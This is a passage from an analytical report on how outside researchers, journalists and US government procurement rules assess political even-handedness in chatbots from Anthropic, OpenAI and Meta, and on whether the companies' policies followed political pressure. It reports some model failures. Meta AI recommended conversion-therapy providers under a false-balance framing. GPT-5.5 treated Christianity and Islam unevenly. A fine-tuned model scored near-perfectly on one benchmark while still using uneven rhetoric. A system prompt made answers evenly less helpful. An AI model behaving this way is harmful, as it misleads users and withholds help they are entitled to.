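When users asked for an argument for a particular side, all the models usually complied. Claude followed 91% of requests to argue for a proposal and 99% of requests to argue against one, and GPT followed 83% and 98%. These results are encouraging for Anthropic and OpenAI, which both promise to make the case for a wide range of views, but they do not show that the arguments were equally good. Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking the model grader against human coders.

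### A rerun of Anthropic's test

The closest outside check on a company's own evaluation comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's public set of paired prompts on newer models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored 90% for even-handedness, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. Anthropic had reported 95% for Opus 4.7. A different grader or different settings may explain the gap, but Claude no longer had a clear lead over GPT.

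Phan and colleagues also built a harder test from 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to describe both subjects as good and then both as bad, using several wordings. One score measures whether the model's rhetoric is similar for the two subjects, and the other measures how helpful its answers are.

| Model | Similar rhetoric | Helpfulness |
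|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity at length under ten headings. When asked the same about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique of particular laws and movements. A user who saw only one answer would have little reason to complain.

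Anthropic advises that instructions like those in Claude's system prompt make a model more even-handed. In testing, the prompt did make Claude's rhetoric more similar for the two sides, but only by making many fully helpful answers partly helpful. Under Anthropic's definition, equally weak help for both sides counts as even-handed, though few users would want it.

The low scores for rhetoric probably overstate the bias, because some pairs are poor matches, such as empathy and logic, or the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. An accurate writer would describe Piker and Fuentes differently. The scores also vary by grader. GPT-5.5 received 38.0% for rhetoric when it graded itself, 26.8% from Gemini and 41.7% from Claude.

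The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts to treat the two sides alike. Its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%, but it scored only 61.5% on using similar rhetoric for both sides. A model can therefore get a near-perfect score on Anthropic's test and still use a good deal of uneven language, so there is reason for caution about the 99% that Anthropic reported for its latest models.

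### Why the results differ

Grok 4.3's political lean varied with the test. The model leaned left in the Post's short answers and right on several Swedish issues. When Phan and colleagues made models choose between pairs of US policies, Grok landed somewhat right of centre, GPT-5.5 close to Joe Biden, and Claude Opus 4.7 about halfway between Biden and the centre.

These tests use different kinds of prompts. An open question lets the model choose which arguments to include. A writing task about a specific proposal suggests a direction. A forced choice makes the model state a preference it might never express in ordinary conversation.

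Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* illustrates the problem with forced choices. The think tank gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and pressed them up to five times when they would not answer. On one quiz, Grok came out further right than in earlier research, but on the other it came out as an "establishment liberal". Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to answer. OpenAI might count a political refusal as bias, but Anthropic trains Claude to decline to state personal preferences.

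The country also matters. In a similar study using American issues, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Sweden's politics are generally further left, for instance on taxes and welfare. An answer favouring publicly funded healthcare could therefore seem moderate in Stockholm but left-wing in Texas.

The tests also define the centre differently. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall define it as whatever American readers perceive as unslanted. The Post defines it as an answer that mentions both sides, and in the Swedish study it depends on where eight parties stand. The same model can therefore do well by one standard and badly by another.

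### Conversion therapy and false balance

Most of these tests reward a model for presenting more than one side, which could do harm in some cases. In April 2025, the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD reported that Meta AI, running on the new Llama 4, had listed conversion therapy among therapeutic approaches that "some individuals explore" and recommended several providers, according to The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy*. Conversion therapy attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Meta AI also said the practice was controversial.

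GLAAD called this "both-sidesism" that treats junk science as equal to established facts, and said that all major medical, psychiatric and psychological organisations have condemned conversion therapy. The criticism is right on substance, because the word "controversial" suggests that experts are still debating the practice, and disagreement among people does not make it a reasonable treatment option.

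GLAAD's finding is weaker evidence about Meta's policy. A few alarming answers do not show how often the fault occurs, and without Llama 3's answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether Meta's push for "both sides" caused it. The finding does show why it matters that Meta's statement has no rule against false balance. GLAAD did not test whether ChatGPT or Claude would make the same mistake.

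The Post's test had a similar problem. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquering new territory, saying that it could strengthen the US economy, and the Post's scoring counted that as balance.

### Can a chatbot be neutral at all?

Some researchers think the companies are pursuing something impossible. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are political positions too. They also argue that the ideal of neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility, and that staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

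They also give technical reasons. Training introduces biases, and an LLM that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

Fisher and colleagues think developers should still aim for neutrality, which can be a matter of degree, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer is safe and clear but unhelpful. Presenting all reasonable views is fairer, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and giving weak views equal treatment can mislead people. Developers can also label slanted answers, or let users choose among models with different leanings.

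The companies' best reply is that they can remove recognisable faults without finding a perfect centre. A company can reduce the behaviours that OpenAI scores, or the unequal help that Anthropic measures, without deciding which view on abortion is correct. The two camps are close enough that Ruth Appel, who co-wrote the impossibility paper, also worked on Anthropic's evaluation.

This reply answers the claim that testing is pointless, but someone must still make political choices about which issues to include, which two positions to pair and when the evidence is strong enough to end the debate. Anthropic's paired format suits a country with two main parties better than it suits Sweden, where eight parties can hold several positions on the same proposal.

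### What each method can establish

The companies promised different things, so no single test can settle whether all three succeeded.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by American readers | Whether users on both sides perceive a slant in ordinary answers | Whether the answers are accurate |
| The Post's short answers | Which arguments a model includes when space is tight | How balanced its longer answers are |
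| Swedish writing tasks | Whether a model will argue for and against many proposals | Whether the arguments are equally good |
| Paired prompts | Whether opposing requests receive similar help | Whether a difference between two answers is justified |
| Political quizzes | Which option a model picks under pressure | How it handles everyday questions |

The reader ratings and the Post's questions are the most relevant tests for OpenAI, because it promises in its Model Spec that ChatGPT will not steer people who ask an ordinary question. OpenAI had not fully met that aim by mid-2026, judging by this evidence. Paired prompts are the fairest test of Anthropic's promise of equal help, and Claude does well on them, but not when the test also covers tone and framing.

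Meta is the hardest to judge. The Post, the Swedish researchers and the Center for AI Safety all left its models out of their main comparisons. Brookings included Llama and found no meaningful move to the right among mainstream chatbots other than Grok, which gives little support to Meta's claim to have reduced the left lean. But quizzes are a poor test of whether Llama can explain both sides of an issue. A better test would put the same open questions to Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 and have liberal and conservative readers rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

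## Whether the policies were independent of political pressure

A company might promise political balance because it wants a better chatbot, because conservatives have complained, or because a new administration can reward or punish it. These motives can coexist, and most of the public evidence about them is what each company did before and after political events.

| Date | Companies | Politics and government |
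|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic starts training Claude on politically relevant traits | Critics attack Google's Gemini over its images |
| May 2024 | OpenAI publishes the first Model Spec | |
| November 2024 | | Donald Trump wins the presidential election |
| January 2025 | Meta announces the end of US fact-checking; OpenAI drops "politically unbiased" from its policy blueprint | Trump takes office |
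| February 2025 | OpenAI rewrites the Model Spec; Anthropic begins manual tests with paired prompts | |
| April 2025 | Meta launches Llama 4 and says LLMs have leaned left | |
| July 2025 | OpenAI promises new bias tests | Trump signs Executive Order 14319 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its evaluation | The White House's AI adviser criticises Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its automated evaluation | |
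| December 2025 | | The White House budget office issues memo M-26-04 |
| February 2026 | | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |

The executive order cannot have caused the policies themselves, because all three companies had started on them before July 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic had started before the election. But conservatives were already complaining about chatbots in early 2024, so even the oldest policies could have been partly a response to those complaints.

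### What the executive order requires

Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025. It covers only what the federal government buys. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private marketplace but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. His main target was diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

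Agencies may buy only LLMs that developers have built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

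A vendor can meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing relevant documents, such as the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's published evaluation are examples. Read literally, the exception for judgements that are accessible to users would let a vendor sell a model with a declared political slant, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for a neutral tool.

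New contracts must also penalize vendors that break the terms and don't fix the problem within a reasonable period. If the agency ends the contract for that reason, the vendor pays the decommissioning costs, presumably the cost of removing the model and switching to another. This risk could make a vendor avoid anything an official might call ideological, even where the order allows it.

### What the December memo added

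Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance for agencies. OMB director Russell Vought issued it three weeks late, on December 11, 2025, as memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo set two levels of disclosure.

At the minimum level, agencies must ask every LLM vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. A vendor can supply all of these without testing its model for political bias.

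At the enhanced level, an agency can also request system prompts and details of content filters and of any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations, if its planned use calls for them. It can ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests too. Vought gave the example of "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics".

That example closely resembles the method Anthropic had published a month earlier, but this does not prove that OMB borrowed it. Vought did not mention Anthropic, and matched pairs are a standard tool in bias research. Researchers have long sent employers identical CVs under different names, for instance. Anthropic could not have copied the memo either, because the manual version of its method was ten months older.

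Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo expires two years after its date unless OMB decides otherwise. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them where feasible. Agencies also don't have to apply the rules to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, which may reduce the order's leverage over Meta, whose Llama models anyone can download.

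The memo's tone is calmer than the order's. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) pointed out that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title, and that the guidance reads more like rules for high-risk contracts. Vought also left out "such as DEI" when he restated the neutrality principle.

### How agencies applied the rules in 2026

Agencies have interpreted the principles differently. In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a contract clause that is stricter than Trump's order. The order prohibited developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, but under the clause a model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whatever the developer intended.

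Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs "where feasible", and fix any systematic bias at their own expense. They must also check compliance every year. If a contractor does not correct a violation in time, the department can withhold payment. The clause does not yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts.

The clause has the same weakness as Meta's promise to present both sides. An accurate answer about a popular falsehood disadvantages the people who believe it, so a contractor could find that the clause's requirements for truth-seeking and neutrality conflict.

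The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, first tightened its rules and then loosened them. Its March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles. The June draft removed that qualifier and required contractors to ensure compliance (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). One industry group objected that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

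The final clause, which took effect on October 19, mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). GSA also weakened the penalty by capping a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

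Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, greeted the missing term with "Hallelujah", Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could label any content "ideological" and use that as a reason to reject a company.

The Pentagon issued its guidance on October 20. The guidance gave procurement staff templates for applying the principles, and staff can adapt these templates to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Compliance with the White House directives remains mandatory.

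Civil society groups have also questioned whether the administration applies its standard fairly. A coalition warned OMB that buying or deploying xAI's Grok violates the order, and a writer from one of its member organisations accused the administration in Lawfare of accepting certain biases. Outside evidence on Grok's political leaning is mixed. Still, uneven enforcement would give companies reason to worry about which biases officials notice.

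### Signs of political pressure

Meta's statement matches the politics of the time most closely. On January 7, 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and described the recent elections as a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. Three months later, in its Llama 4 post, Meta accepted the conservative complaint that LLMs had leaned left.

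Meta then compared Llama 4's political bias with Grok's. Elon Musk had promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and he was working in the Trump administration when Llama 4 came out. The comparison gave little information about how biased Llama was, but it could reassure conservatives.

The technology site 404 Media ran a headline about Meta pushing Llama 4 "to the right", and The Advocate used similar words when it covered GLAAD's complaint about conversion therapy.

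Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate DEI programmes, sued Meta in late April 2025 because Meta AI had falsely linked him to the Capitol riot. Under a settlement that August, he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. The lawsuit came after the Llama 4 launch, so it cannot explain Meta's statement at the launch, but it shows that conservative pressure reached Meta's later work on bias.

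OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec within a month of Trump's second inauguration. It presented the rewrite as a defence of "intellectual freedom", and most of the slanted answers it rejected were progressive. The new version also addressed the misgendering question, which Trump later used in his order.

OpenAI denied that it was trying to please the new administration, telling the technology site TechCrunch in February 2025 that the changes reflected a long-held belief in giving users more control. A company would probably deny this even if it were true, so the earlier Model Spec is better evidence.

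The commercial incentive grew after July. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their evaluations after Trump listed evaluations among the documents that could help a vendor comply, and before OMB finished its guidance. But a vendor could have given such documents to agencies privately, and publication also helped with journalists, researchers and other customers.

### Signs of independence

The best evidence that OpenAI's policy was independent of political pressure is the May 2024 draft of the Model Spec, which already made objectivity a default when Joe Biden was president and the election was six months away.

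Some of OpenAI's later changes are also hard to explain as attempts to please conservatives. In January 2025, when a promise of political neutrality would have been most welcome in Washington, the company deleted "politically unbiased by default" from its policy blueprint. The February Model Spec was also firmer about evidence than the 2024 draft.

Anthropic publicly described its character training in June 2024 but did not publish the explicitly political traits until November 2025, so their early-2024 date rests on the company's own account. Its manual tests with paired prompts began in February 2025, after the inauguration but five months before the executive order.

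Meta has less evidence that its policy was independent of political pressure. It reported fewer needless refusals when it launched Llama 3 in April 2024, so its effort to make Llama answer more questions began before Trump's return to office. But that effort concerned refusals in general, and Meta did not present it at the time as a correction for left-wing bias.

All three companies also have a business reason to avoid a slant, whoever is president, because a chatbot that annoys half the country loses customers. Anthropic said it wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. That motive is plausible, since readers of all parties in Hall's research preferred answers they considered unslanted.

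However, this incentive also existed in 2023. It can explain why the companies wanted balance, but not why Meta chose April 2025 to describe the problem as a left-wing lean.

### Anthropic's conflict with the administration

Anthropic's evaluation did not win the administration's favour, if that was its purpose. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to obtain regulations that would benefit it and of trying to bring in "woke AI" through state laws.

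Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on October 21. He stressed the company's work for the government and rejected the claim that its models were unusually biased. As evidence, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, and the reader ratings that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had published in May. Those ratings gave no reason to single out Anthropic, although Republicans had perceived a slant in its models too.

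Anthropic published its automated evaluation about three weeks after Amodei used bias figures to defend the company in a political dispute. The evaluation may already have been in development for months, which would explain the date, and Anthropic already had a manual version. But Amodei's use of the figures shows that Anthropic understood their political value.

The larger conflict began in early 2026 over military use. Anthropic wanted safeguards against using Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon said it was not interested in such uses but insisted on unrestricted access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

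On February 27, Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, as Ma (2026) reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*.

Trump called Anthropic "woke" three months after the company published its high even-handedness scores. He was objecting to its limits on military use, not to Claude's answers about taxes or abortion. A company can therefore become a political target even if its chatbot treats both parties equally, and the president calling a company "woke" is not evidence that its chatbot leans left.

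The courts have disagreed about the government's actions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the actions were unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She also found Hegseth's designation under one law arbitrary, but said the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor.

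A month later, a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation under another procurement law, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Neither ruling was about whether Claude is politically biased.

Conservatives were divided over the dispute. In the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and an affiliate of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance backed Anthropic in outside briefs. A senior fellow at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute supported the Pentagon. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that the military need not depend on a supplier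 whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

The administration was also divided over Anthropic. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". A day later, a senior Pentagon official said the company was still a supply-chain risk. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission had placed orders for Claude in May and July.

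The dispute shows that Anthropic was willing to risk government business over some of its principles, which makes it less likely that the company does whatever the White House wants. But the dispute is weak evidence of why Anthropic published a bias test, because a company can refuse a demand it considers dangerous and still try to please its critics on an issue where it already agrees with them and has less to lose.

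### Origin and timing at each company

Meta's policy looks the least independent. Meta had begun working on refusals before Trump's return, but it publicly committed to correcting a left-wing lean afterwards, alongside other changes that conservatives had wanted. Meta's comparison of Llama with Grok strengthens the impression that it was writing partly for conservatives. This is an inference from timing and wording, and there is no public evidence that an official asked Meta to change Llama.

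OpenAI's commitment to objectivity clearly predates the administration. The February 2025 revision is harder to judge. OpenAI kept the main idea and improved the rules on evidence, but the revision's language and examples addressed conservative complaints much more often than progressive ones. Politics probably affected how OpenAI presented the policy more than whether it had one. The October evaluation followed from tests OpenAI had promised in July, but it made that promise in the same month as the order.

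Anthropic has a good case that its policy began independently of political pressure, although part of that case depends on its own account of its training. It is less clear that the timing of the November evaluation was independent, since the company had a federal customer to satisfy and a recent accusation to answer. However, Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, which neither purpose required, and this let outsiders find weaknesses that its own scores had not shown.
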